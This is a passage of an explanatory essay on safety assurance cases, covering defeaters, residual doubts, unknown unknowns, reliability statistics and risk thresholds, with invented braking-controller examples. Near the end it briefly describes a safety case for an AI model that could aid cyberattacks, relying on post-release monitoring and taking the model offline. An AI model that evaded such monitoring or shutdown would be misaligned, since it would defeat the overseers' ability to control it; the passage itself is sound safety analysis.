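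Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) returned to the same argument in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* to find out whether it had been worth the effort. They asked CERN's experts about the defeaters that the engineers had identified but the available documents did not cover. The experts confirmed all of them and added only a few others. Viger and colleagues conclude that the method finds most valid doubts and raises few false ones.

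The first half of that conclusion is less certain than the second. The experts could add only doubts that occurred to them, so the study can't show how many doubts everyone missed. Three of the study's authors were CERN experts who had reviewed the original argument, and another three worked for Critical Systems Labs, which developed the software for writing the argument. Still, it is impressive that engineers working mainly from published documents found real gaps in a system that had taken about ten years to build.

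The later study also uses "residual" more loosely, for uncertainties that the argument cannot completely eliminate, and says that these may need further investigation. In Assurance 2.0, a doubt that needs further investigation is still an open defeater. Anyone comparing the number of residual doubts in two cases should therefore first check what "residual" means in each.

### What to write about a doubt

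These notations show where a doubt belongs in an argument, but they give less guidance on what to write about it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form. They reviewed 46 papers, some of them about related practices such as documenting AI models, and derived 16 criteria for a good record. The resulting card has these fields:

| Part of the card | What it asks for |
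|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, tag, type, version, date, and status (for example open, mitigated or residual) |
| What? | The affected part of the case, a description of the doubt, and its source |
| Why? | The reason for raising or dismissing the doubt, the assumptions behind it, and its severity or impact |
| Who? | The tools used and the expertise of the people involved |
| When? | The event that triggers the problem, how often it occurs, and the phase of the system's life |
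| Where? | The component and the operating conditions |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, how reliable these are, their limitations, and any residual risks |
| Comments | Anything else |

One of the two completed cards in the paper is about a small drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, the drone can alternate between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The "Why?" section describes a hidden weakness in the safety argument, which relied on the sensors to compensate for each other's errors even though badly calibrated sensors can amplify them.

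A form can be fully filled in and still contain an unclear answer. According to the same card, evasive manoeuvres were more than 1.5 seconds late, and this broke a two-second limit. A 1.6-second delay would not break that limit by itself, so a reviewer would need to ask what else took time.

The card's "type" field draws on earlier classifications, including the one in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched papers from 2004 to 2024 and kept those that contained both safety arguments and defeaters. Including their own work on drones, they collected six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of them independently labelled the defeaters, and the team then merged overlapping labels into seven categories: logical fallacies, operating context, validity of evidence, requirements, system structure, deliberate attacks,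 and uncertainty.

The dismissed alarms fit at least two of these categories, because a human error may have weakened the evidence. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge such overlaps and warn that fixed categories could discourage people from looking for new kinds of doubt. Six arguments are too few to show which kinds are common, so the taxonomy is more useful as a checklist for teams that can't think of any more doubts.

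No user study has yet tested whether Defeater Cards help. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team makes a case look robust by leaving out serious doubts or filling its records with minor ones. A better form can't prevent this. Hawkins (2025) argues in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that improving the process of writing a safety case will do more good than new notations and tools. This is probably right about finding doubts, since a card is useful only after someone has had the doubt. But once a team has found one, a fixed set of questions makes it harder to accept the doubt without giving a reason.

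### A record for the dismissed alarms

A residual doubt also needs an owner, someone who has to act if circumstances change. The card has no field for an owner. It records the contributors' expertise but not their names, to protect their privacy. A company could list a role as the owner instead of a person.

The record below does so for the dismissed alarms. Its details are invented. Suppose the tool raised 60 alarms, and two reviewers separately judged each one to be false. On the company's earlier projects, pairs of reviewers wrongly dismissed one alarm in 2,000. If the new alarms are similar and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 60 was real is

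1 − (1999/2000)⁶⁰ ≈ 3%.

The grade compares the resulting risk with a threshold that the company and the evaluators agreed on beforehand.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt | At least one of the 60 dismissed alarms was real, so the software could stop while the vehicle is moving. |
| Location | The step from "reviewers judged every undecided alarm false" to "the software will not stop on an error of these kinds". |
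| Status | Residual. The team has neither confirmed nor refuted the doubt. |
| Reason for leaving it | A tool that could settle the remaining alarms would cost more than the reduction in risk is worth. If the software stops, the driver hears a warning and can still brake. |
| Evidence | Two separate sets of review notes; error rates from earlier projects, which suggest a 3% chance that a real error remains. The estimate could be too low if this code is harder to review. |
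| Grade | Low likelihood and serious possible consequences; risk below the agreed threshold. |
| Owner | The head of software verification, who keeps the record up to date. The person who accepts the risk signs separately. |
| Reopen if | Someone changes a flagged part of the code; the software stops on an error of this kind in a test or on the road; the company finds a wrongly dismissed alarm on any project; or the company wants to use the controller in a vehicle without a driver. |

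## Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

The company could record its doubt about the dismissed alarms because someone had thought of it. A gap in knowledge that people have identified is a known unknown. For example, the company knows that it doesn't know whether one of the alarms was real, or on which trip a second sensor will fail. An unknown unknown is a gap that nobody involved has identified, and the company's knowledge of the controller may have any number of these.

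Safety researchers also call known unknowns epistemic and unknown unknowns ontological, as Gohar and colleagues do in their classification of defeaters. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), a paper on automated driving, suggests as a rule of thumb that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty its correctness. If the company has used only a few records to estimate how often its sensors fail, its model of the sensors may be inaccurate. If the model doesn't account for mist on the glass in front of them, it is incorrect. The paper concedes that the boundary is blurred. For example, a model that leaves out mist will also give an inaccurate failure rate.

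### Whose knowledge, and when

The same gap can be known to one person and unknown to another. The misting glass was an unknown unknown for the company until an engineer noticed that all three sensors sit behind one pane, though the glass supplier may have known about the misting for years. A company can also lose such knowledge, for instance if the engineer leaves and nobody reads her notes. After an accident, people easily believe that the cause was obvious all along. Naming a group and a date is therefore clearer, as in "unknown to the project team when the evaluators approved the controller".

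Suppose a test driver saw that spray from a lorry hid the car ahead from the sensors, but never reported it. Under the definition above, this is not an unknown unknown, because one person involved has identified it. For the evaluators it might as well be one, since nothing in the assurance case mentions spray. But the remedy is to ask the test drivers, which would reveal the problem provided they don't expect to get into trouble for answering. Further analysis might never find it.

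Sometimes everyone relies on an assumption that nobody has stated. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's term for this, "unknown knowns". For example, the whole company may take for granted that drivers keep the glass clean. Once someone points this out, fixing the case can be fairly simple, because the company can add the assumption and some evidence for it without changing the rest of the argument.

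A category whose members are unknown, such as "new devices may interfere with the sensors", is harder to classify. The general doubt is a known unknown, because people can write it down and investigate it, but a particular roadside transmitter that nobody has thought of is still an unknown unknown. Naming the category helps if the company can learn something about all its members at once, for example from records of how often interference of any origin has disturbed similar sensors. This is harder for broader categories, and hardest for the broadest, "something else may go wrong".

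People can also foresee a rare event without knowing how often it will happen. Ash from a volcano could coat the glass and blind all three sensors, but nobody at the company knows how often a vehicle would drive through ash. This is a known unknown, but it counts as a residual doubt only if the company can show that the risk is below the threshold for concern. The company might be able to show this without knowing the frequency if the risk would be low even on a pessimistic guess, perhaps because the controller warns the driver as soon as it loses its sensors. If the company can't put an upper limit on the risk, the doubt remains an open defeater.

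### Why an unidentified doubt can't be residual

Only a known unknown can be a residual doubt, because people can't mark, examine and accept a doubt they haven't had. A company that describes all remaining surprises as "residual" is claiming to have accepted risks that it has never considered. Bloomfield and Rushby warn in the manifesto that unidentified doubts can also make a case defeasible. The company would then no longer be justified in calling the controller safe.

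Bloomfield and Rushby write that nobody can know whether a list of hazards is complete, so an argument based on one can't show that a system is safe in all circumstances, only that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". A company that had never looked for hazards could truthfully say the same, so the claim's value depends on how well people have searched.

### Putting the unidentified into the argument

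An assurance case usually deals with unknown unknowns through a side-claim that the company has found all the hazards. A single overlooked hazard makes this claim false, and nobody can verify it by checking the list, which contains only the hazards already found. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting the claim with evidence that the team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. They would judge the analysis by the method's track record and the care taken, rather than by the number of hazards found.

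Evidence of diligence describes how the team worked, so it may give little support to the side-claim, which is about the world. I. J. Good's measure of evidence, introduced with the controller, shows how little support it can give. Suppose a team would produce a careful-looking report 95% of the time if it had found every hazard and 90% of the time if it had missed one. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06 and its logarithm is close to zero, so the report hardly helps to distinguish a complete list of hazards from an incomplete one.

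The method's track record can be more informative. If analysts used the same method on 40 similar vehicles, and an overlooked hazard was later found in two of them, the company could start from a 5% chance that its own list is incomplete. This estimate assumes that the new controller resembles the earlier vehicles. It also leaves out any hazards in those vehicles that haven't been found yet, so the true figure is probably higher. The track record can therefore give the side-claim some support, but some doubt about it will always remain.

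An author can record that something may be missing instead of claiming that nothing is. In their manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this for unfinished arguments. An author who can't yet make a step deductive adds a side-claim labelled "something missing here" and leaves it unsupported, as a constant reminder of the gap. In one example, they list two doubts about a statistical model and add a third item called "other doubts" because they aren't sure the list is complete. For rough calculations of where a team should work next, they suggest giving such a placeholder a confidence of only 1%, so that its effect on the result is easy to see.

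An author can also raise the same issue as a defeater, such as "the list of hazards is incomplete". The defeater negates the side-claim, but it commits its author to much less, because someone can suspect a gap without giving details. Finding another hazard would confirm the defeater. The company could then add that hazard to the list, but anyone could raise the same objection to the longer list. The company can't refute the defeater, because it can't prove that the list is complete. The defeater could therefore stay open forever and leave the top claim unsupported.

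The December 2025 report by Bloomfield and Rushby appears to allow the company to mark the defeater as residual, since it says that residual concerns may represent "a missing or unknown subcase". The defeater would then count as false, and the argument would be treated as if the list were complete. To justify this, the company would have to show that whatever it has overlooked carries insignificant risk. Since it can't assess undescribed hazards one by one, it would need an upper limit on their combined risk.

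The company would need evidence from testing or operation, as well as an argument about the design, to establish that limit. Without that evidence, "something is missing here" is a useful note during development but shouldn't remain as a residual doubt at the final evaluation.

### Searching more systematically

The most direct response to unknown unknowns is to turn more of them into known unknowns. Structured methods of hazard analysis replace the question "what could go wrong?" with a fixed set of narrower questions. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts ask, for each command a controller can give, what happens if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. Asking what happens if the braking command stops too soon might lead an analyst to notice that a low obstacle can drop out of the sensors'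 view just before the vehicle reaches it, causing the controller to release the brakes.

*Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (2017) extends STPA so that analysts also record how much they know about each path from a cause to a hazard. These include paths they would otherwise have considered only implicitly and paths that were unknown at first. The paper argues that admitting the analysis is still incomplete gives better assurance than claiming to know for certain how serious a hazard is, especially early in a project.

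People can search the argument itself in a similar way. Assurance 2.0 allows only a handful of standard kinds of argument step, so Bloomfield and Rushby think people, and perhaps software, could check each step against a list of typical flaws. They also use industry standards as a source of doubts. In a drone example, every objective of a relevant standard that the argument doesn't yet meet becomes a defeater.

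All these prompts come from experience with earlier systems, so they work to the extent that a new system's failures broadly resemble old ones. A controller that uses a new type of sensor may have a weakness that none of the standard questions brings to mind.

An independent team may notice problems that the first team has stopped seeing. In the manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking such a team to write a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed, just as an attacker needs only one weakness in a computer system. A team that starts from scratch may raise doubts irrelevant to the original argument, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose first turning the original case around so that its claims become a source of defeaters.

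Basing challenges on the case's own claims makes them more relevant but probably less surprising. If the first team never thought of spray, its case has no claim about spray to challenge. It would be sensible for at least some challengers to look for problems before they read the case.

### Known and unknown driving scenarios

A longer list of hazards doesn't tell the company how much is still missing from it. The automotive standard ISO 21448 tackles this question for hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A sensor may work exactly as its designers intended and still fail to detect a car through spray. The standard calls the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings the "safety of the intended functionality". It divides driving scenarios into four areas:

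| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) regards the explicit treatment of area 3 as the novel part of the standard. Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that identifying a hazard moves it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it moves it to area 1. If test drivers discover the problem with spray, it enters area 2. If the company then makes the controller slow down whenever spray blocks its view, and shows that this is enough, the scenario enters area 1.

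According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for part of a system that brakes for pedestrians, developers first verify that the system meets its requirements in known hazardous scenarios. They then look for unknown ones, and finally estimate how likely the vehicle is to encounter those they haven't found. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) states that developers must evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

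*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Developers therefore have to choose a criterion and defend it. Their estimate will also hold only if the roads, weather and traffic in their tests resemble those their customers will meet, so test drives in a Spanish summer reveal little about the risk in Norwegian snow.

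A single scenario in area 2 can become a residual doubt if its risk is insignificant. For area 3, the company can at best limit the total risk, which may be very expensive. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if hazardous events have a great many rare causes, developers may not be able to afford to find enough of those causes.

If five causes account for nearly all the remaining risk, a year of testing might find all five, and fixing them would make the vehicle much safer. But if 10,000 equally rare causes share the same total risk, each repair removes only one ten-thousandth of it, so the company could repair every problem it found and still have almost all the risk left.

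### Estimating the chance of a new surprise

The company can get some idea of which situation it is in by counting how many causes it has seen exactly once. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, so statisticians call it Good-Turing estimation. If there are N observations, and N₁ types have occurred exactly once, then

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N.

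Suppose the company's test vehicles have recorded 2,000 braking errors, in which the controller braked too late, too early or without need. Engineers have sorted these errors by cause, and 14 of the causes have appeared only once. The chance that the next error will have a new cause is about 14/2,000, or 0.7%. If the vehicles record one error every 50 hours, a new cause should appear about once every 7,100 hours.

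If one of the 2,000 records is picked at random and someone has seen only the other 1,999, its cause will be new to that person only if no other record shares it. This is true of 14 records. The next record will be in almost the same position, because its cause will be new only if no earlier record shares it.

Repeating the calculation shows whether testing is helping. If only four causes have appeared exactly once after 4,000 records, the estimate has fallen to 0.1%. If 26 have, the estimate is still 0.65%, and doubling the testing has made almost no difference. That would suggest there are many rare causes.

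The estimate assumes that the next occasion will come from the same mix of driving conditions as the earlier ones, and that the controller has not changed. It also depends on how the engineers sort the records. If they group glare and spray as "poor visibility", fewer causes will appear only once and the estimate will fall, although the vehicle is no safer. If no cause has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though unseen causes may remain.

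More seriously, the method predicts how often something new will happen but not how bad it will be. The next new cause might make the controller brake a moment early, or it might kill someone. The records also include only surprises that someone noticed, so the company needs a way to detect surprises while the vehicles operate.

### Predicting from operation without failure

Critical failures should be so rare that the company never sees one, which leaves no surprises to count. It can instead use the hours in which nothing went wrong. The method for this, which also lies behind the tenfold prediction for aircraft, is conservative Bayesian inference. The version that Bloomfield and Rushby describe goes as follows:

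1. Assessors state the probability p that the system has no critical faults. They take it from their confidence in the assurance case.
2. A system without such faults never has a critical failure. This is true by definition.
3. A faulty system has some probability q of failing in any given hour. It is the same every hour and doesn't depend on what happened before, so the chance of surviving n hours is (1 − q)ⁿ.
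4. Before anyone knows whether the system is faulty, its chance of surviving n hours is therefore p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.
5. Suppose the system has already survived r hours. Its chance of surviving another m is the chance of surviving all r + m hours divided by the chance of surviving the first r:

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ⁺ᵐ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ].

6. Nobody knows q, so the assessors use the value that makes this result as low as possible.

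The last step makes the method conservative. Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo proved that no other set of beliefs about q gives a worse prediction for the same p. The worst value of q is neither very high nor very low, because a fault that causes frequent failures would probably have caused one in the first r hours, and a fault that almost never causes a failure would probably not cause one in the next m hours either.

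For p = 95% and 1,000 hours without failure, the formula gives these results:

| Further hours | Worst possible fault | Lowest chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Fails about once in 1,400 hours | 98.7% |
| 10,000 | Fails about once in 4,100 hours | 96.4% |
| 100,000 | Fails about once in 21,000 hours | 95.3% |

The chance never falls below 95%, because a system without critical faults will survive any number of hours. Most of the result therefore comes from the assessors' initial confidence. The 1,000 hours of testing raise the chance of surviving the next 10,000 hours by only 1.4 percentage points. If the assessors had started with 50% confidence, the chance after the same testing would be only about 60%.

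The method is useful against unknown unknowns because its prediction covers failures from any cause, including hazards that nobody listed. But p depends on the side-claim that the company has found all the hazards. If the company is too confident in its list, p will be too high, and 1,000 uneventful hours won't reveal the mistake.

It is also hard to check whether people who claim 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes testing the theory by experiment. But as the paper points out, nobody expects software of this quality to reveal faults after development or to fail in operation, so researchers have little to compare with the predictions.

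Assessors can assign probabilities to several ranges of failure rates instead of using a single figure for the chance that a system is free of faults. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst prediction that fits these probabilities. They emphasise that an assumption is conservative only with respect to a particular question. The table gives a small example, in which the worst fault for the next 1,000 hours is not the worst for the next 10,000.

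The assumption that each hour is independent of the others causes more trouble. A thousand trips along the same dry motorway may amount to little more than one test repeated a thousand times. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers an assessor who wants to show that a system's failure rate is below some limit but doubts that the tests are independent. As successful tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero.

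This happens because a very long run of successes may mean either that the system is extremely reliable or that each test simply repeats the result of the one before. If every system has at least a small failure rate, the second explanation becomes more likely as the run gets longer. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that the fall doesn't occur if the system might have no faults at all, since a perfect system would also produce an endless run of successes. In its example, an assessor starts out 70% confident that a reactor protection system has no faults, and this initial confidence again prevents the fall.

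Conditions must also stay the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can override a self-driving vehicle's planned manoeuvre. The paper treats the monitor's decisions as independent and its driving conditions as stable, and acknowledges that independence is at best an approximation. It also finds that if a log counts the monitor's mistakes without separating needless interventions from missed dangers, assessors who try to use it cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

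The method also depends on honest reporting. Bloomfield and Rushby believe that before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, the manufacturer had departed from established safety practice and oversight was weak. They accept that their methods can't work without a genuine safety culture.

If the company updates the controller's software or starts selling the controller in a colder country, it can't assume that the earlier failure-free hours still count in full. Researchers have found ways to reuse some of that evidence when there is good reason to think the change was an improvement. Deliberate attacks are harder to allow for, because an attacker who sends the controller false readings by radio can choose the conditions in which it fails. Failure-free hours before the first attempt are therefore very weak evidence of how reliable the controller will be afterwards.

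## When the risk of a doubt counts as negligible

Hours of operation without failure can raise the company's general confidence in its controller, but each doubt it wants to leave in the assurance case needs its own justification. The burden of proof is on the company to show that the risk from that doubt is below the threshold for concern. If the records are too sparse to settle the question, the doubt remains an open defeater.

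The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long applied a similar rule to aircraft. Under its advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), engineers should assume that one failure may be followed by others on the same flight, unless they show that the combination is "extremely improbable". The fact that nobody remembers two sensors failing together, for example, is not enough to show this.

### Two versions of the test

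Bloomfield and Rushby have described the risk of a doubt in two ways. In their 2022 report, it is the likelihood of activating a fault multiplied by the severity of the failure that follows. Ideally, assessors work out which faults the doubt might conceal, what failures those faults could cause, and how frequent and severe those failures would be, assuming the worst case at each step. For the dismissed alarms, the fault is a real error in the program, the failure is that the software stops, and the harm is a crash because the vehicle didn't brake.

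In their later texts, Bloomfield and Rushby use the test already described, which combines the chance that a doubt was wrongly called residual with the worst consequences that doubt could have.

The later version suits very rare events better. An engineer might calculate that two sensors will fail together on one trip in 33 million. She is surely much more likely than that to have made a wrong assumption somewhere, so the calculated figure accounts for only a small part of the risk.

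The new wording has its own problem, because the two likelihoods have different units. A threshold such as "one in a million per trip" is a rate, whereas the chance that the company is wrong about a doubt is a single probability that covers every vehicle it sells. If there is a 2% chance that it is wrong and the worst consequence is a fatal crash, the company can't compare the risk with its threshold unless it also knows how often such crashes would happen if it were wrong. "Worst possible consequences" therefore has to include the frequency of the harm as well as its severity.

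### The four grades

Bloomfield and Rushby usually judge whether a risk is above the threshold qualitatively, with four grades.

| Grade | Meaning | May it remain at the final evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt by itself poses a risk above the threshold | No; the company must eliminate the doubt or reduce its risk |
| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many like it could together exceed it | Only if its class is manageable |
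| Manageable | A class of minor doubts that together stay below the threshold | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many similar doubts together stay below the threshold | Yes |

"Manageable" describes a class of doubts as a whole. A class of dismissed alarms can stop being manageable as the tool raises more alarms, even if each one remains minor. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that, for such alarms, "10 might be acceptable, but not 100".

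Their example of a negligible doubt is a "style" warning from an analysis tool. Elsewhere they use "negligible" more loosely, for any doubt whose risk is low enough to accept. Their software tool can record the grade of each defeater and report the number in each grade.

The same number of doubts can be harmless or serious depending on how long each fault lasts. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car whose vision system misreads some scenes, each for a different, rare reason. These misreadings add up to frequent failures if each one persists for a while, but a misreading that affects only a single frame, with correct frames before and after it, is an inconsequential "blip".

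### The second sensor

All figures in this example and the next are invented. Suppose the company and the evaluators have agreed on a threshold of one in a million per trip for a failure to brake. To keep severity out of the calculation, the company makes the worst-case assumption that the vehicle meets an obstacle whenever the controller can't brake.

Each of the three sensors fails on one trip in 10,000. If p is this probability and the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same trip is

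3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸.

This is 3 in 100 million, about 33 times lower than the threshold, so the company can apparently leave the doubt as residual.

But multiplying p by p is correct only if the sensors fail independently, and all three sit behind the same pane of glass. Suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures come from something that disables all three at once, such as mist. The chance of losing them together is then

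0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶.

At five in a million, the doubt is significant. A fourth sensor behind the same glass wouldn't help, because the mist would blind it too. Heating the glass or moving one of the sensors might help.

The risk would fall below the threshold only if shared causes accounted for less than about 1% of each sensor's failures. Showing this from service records alone would take a lot of driving. If all three sensors failed together on one trip in a million, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no such failure in three million trips. The company would therefore need about three million trips without a joint failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below one in a million.

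The company may not know whether a shared cause exists. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that mist blinds the sensors at the rate above, this possibility contributes 10% of five in a million, or half the threshold. At 20% it reaches the threshold. The company's opinion about the glass therefore affects the result far more than the small figure it got by assuming independence. Bloomfield and Rushby wouldn't let the company rely on that opinion, because they require it to investigate any suspicion that a step in the argument is wrong.

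The small figure also assumes that every trip begins with three working sensors. The FAA's 1988 rule covers failures that nobody has detected, and these can change the result considerably. Suppose a garage checks the sensors every 100 trips and nothing reports a failure in between. One sensor may then be broken for many trips before a second one fails. Averaged over the 100 trips, the chance that the controller loses its second sensor on a given trip is about 300p², or three in a million, even if the failures are independent. (A monitor that reported each failure immediately would remove most of this increase.)

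### The dismissed alarms

For the alarms, suppose a single reviewer wrongly dismisses one in 200, and that an error missed in this way stops the software on one trip in 100,000. Each alarm then adds

1/200 × 1/100,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

to the risk per trip.

| Dismissed alarms | Risk per trip | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 in 100 million | One-twentieth |
| 10 | 5 in 10 million | Half |
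| 20 | 1 in a million | Equal |
| 100 | 5 in a million | Five times as high |

One alarm is a minor doubt. Ten form a manageable class, but 100 do not. This agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb, but only because of the figures chosen here. If a missed error stopped the software on one trip in 1,000, even a single alarm would be significant. It's also debatable whether ten alarms are acceptable at half the threshold, because the 2022 report requires risks to be "well below" the threshold, while the later texts require only that they be below it.

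The company's record in the assurance case covered 60 alarms. If only one reviewer had judged each alarm, together they would carry a risk of three in a million. Two reviewers judged each one, and at the recorded error rate for pairs, one in 2,000, the risk is three in 10 million. The company can leave this class of alarms as residual only because of the second reviewer.

Adding up the alarms in this way is valid even if the reviewers' mistakes tend to occur together, for example because a reviewer was tired. As long as the error rate is right for this program, the average number of mistakes stays the same, although the chance of having several at once changes.

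The average can still be misleading. The chance that two sensors fail is roughly the same for every trip, but the program either contains an error or doesn't. With ten alarms, there is about a 95% chance that the reviewers were right every time and that this doubt will never cause a failure. Otherwise there is probably one real error, and every vehicle carries a risk of one in 100,000 per trip, which is ten times the threshold. If customers make 100 million trips a year, the average is 50 failures a year from this cause, but the company should expect either none or about 1,000.

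This is another reason to prefer the later version of the test, in which assessors consider separately how likely the company is to be wrong and what would happen if it were. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider the extreme case in which reviewers were wrong to dismiss every alarm. Each error might appear very rarely, but together they could cause failures too often. With ten alarms and the figures above, the software would stop on one trip in 10,000. When the combined risk is too high, Bloomfield and Rushby require action, so the company could no longer reject a better tool or a second analysis as too expensive.

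### Splitting a large doubt

A company with 100 dismissed alarms could still pass them by dividing them into smaller classes. If the alarms were spread evenly across ten modules, the company could treat each module as a separate class. Each class would then have half the threshold risk, so the company could call all ten manageable even though their combined risk was five times the threshold.

The company could do the same to a single significant doubt. The risk that something blinds all three sensors was five in a million. If the company divides this equally among mist, frost, mud, salt, insects and low sun, it gets six doubts, each just below the threshold. If it also argues that these are different kinds of doubt, it never has to add them up.

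Splitting a doubt is often sensible because different causes can need different remedies. A heater, for example, removes frost but not insects. A rule against splitting would make cases less informative. A limit on the combined risk of all residual doubts, set before anyone divides them, would be better because splitting a doubt would not increase the total risk allowed. The grades don't include such a limit. Bloomfield and Rushby compare each class with the threshold, and the people writing the case decide what counts as a class.

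Aviation offers a precedent for setting a limit on total risk first and deriving the individual limits from it. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, the general objective for all of an aircraft's systems is less than one accident in 10 million hours. Engineers assume that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each may occur at most once in a billion hours. This individual limit depends on the assumed number of conditions. An aircraft with 1,000 of them, all exactly at their limits, could have an accident every million hours.

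If the controller's threshold of one in a million applied to all residual doubts together, ten dismissed alarms would use half of it. Independent sensor failures would use another 3%, leaving a little under half for all other doubts.

### Where thresholds come from

Bloomfield and Rushby don't say what the threshold should be. A company can look to regulators for figures, but it has to check what each figure limits.

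The limit of one in a billion hours applies to catastrophic failure conditions, which the FAA defines, as quoted by Bloomfield and Rushby, as those "which would prevent continued safe flight and landing". Failures with milder effects are allowed to happen more often. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* calls for a "logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between a failure condition's probability and its severity. A later edition, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers major failure conditions in a separate section from hazardous and catastrophic ones. A single limit on probability therefore suits only doubts with similar consequences. The controller can have a single limit because the company treats every failure to brake as equally bad.

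The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, sets limits on a person's yearly risk of death. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggests that a risk above one in 1,000 is normally intolerable for a worker, as is a risk above one in 10,000 for a member of the public. It regards a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a risk may be tolerable, but those responsible for it must still consider reducing it.

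The company has to convert its threshold before it can make a comparison. Suppose a customer makes 1,000 trips a year, and one failure to brake in 100 kills the driver. A threshold of one in a million per trip then allows a yearly risk of death of

1,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

This is a tenth of the HSE's limit for the public, but ten times the level it regards as broadly acceptable. To meet that level, the company would need a threshold of one in 10 million per trip. The independent sensor failures would still pass, at 3 in 100 million, but ten dismissed alarms would no longer pass, because their risk would be five times the threshold.

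The threshold also looks less strict across the whole fleet. At 100 million trips a year, a one-in-a-million chance per trip allows 100 failures to brake a year. Even a suitable limit for the complete controller would be too high for its residual doubts, because the risks that the company knows and accepts already account for part of that limit.

### When nobody can estimate the consequences

The weakest figure in the alarm calculation is how often a missed error would stop the software, because nobody can measure the frequency of an error they haven't found. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that historical experience and conservative probability models will eventually help.

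The worst-case method for predicting from operation without failure shows how this could work. Suppose the company knows only that there is a 5% chance that at least one of ten dismissed alarms was real. It has driven n test trips without the software stopping. If a real error would stop the software with some unknown probability q on each trip, the chance that it does so on the next trip is

0.05q(1 − q)ⁿ / [0.95 + 0.05(1 − q)ⁿ].

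The risk is highest when q is about 1/n, where the formula gives roughly 0.019/n. After 19,000 test trips without a stop, the risk on the next trip is at most about one in a million, even though nobody knows how often the error would occur. This bound holds only if the test trips resemble the customers' trips, and the company still has to defend the figure of 5%.

Barrett and colleagues faced a harder problem when they applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case for an AI model that someone might use for cyberattacks. Part of the case covered completely new kinds of attack, and nobody could test whether the model was capable of these because nobody understood them yet. The developer would instead watch for them after releasing the model. It would have a day to detect one, five days to revise the safety case and another day to take the model offline.

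Barrett and colleagues then supposed there was a residual doubt about whether the developer would detect such an attack within a day. To judge the risk, experts would have to estimate how likely an attack was to go unnoticed for longer and how much harm it would do. But the plan relied on monitoring because nobody could predict the attacks, which also meant that nobody could estimate the risk that the monitoring would be too slow.

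They suggest that one might instead argue that the system is resilient enough to cope with whatever happens. This could be more practical. For example, a hospital may know how long it can work without its computers even if it can't predict what will disable them. But this argument needs its own evidence, and the doubt remains unresolved without it.

### Relying on expert judgement

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend expert review for judging risks, and that review also has to set the threshold below which a risk counts as negligible. They don't ask the experts for exact figures, which is reasonable when a risk is far below the threshold but less reassuring when it is close, particularly if the people judging the risk also set the threshold.

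Experts who avoid numbers can misunderstand one another. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed US-backed landing in Cuba in 1961. Decision-makers were told that the plan had a "fair chance", and they interpreted the phrase differently. The company's record of dismissed alarms can be misread in the same way where the grade is "low likelihood".

Numbers prevent this misunderstanding but are easy to adjust. Gohar and colleagues warn that people can manipulate measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. In the alarm calculation, someone could make 100 alarms acceptable by changing the figure for the reviewers' error rate from one in 200 to one in 2,000, and a reader who saw only the final risk would have no reason to object.

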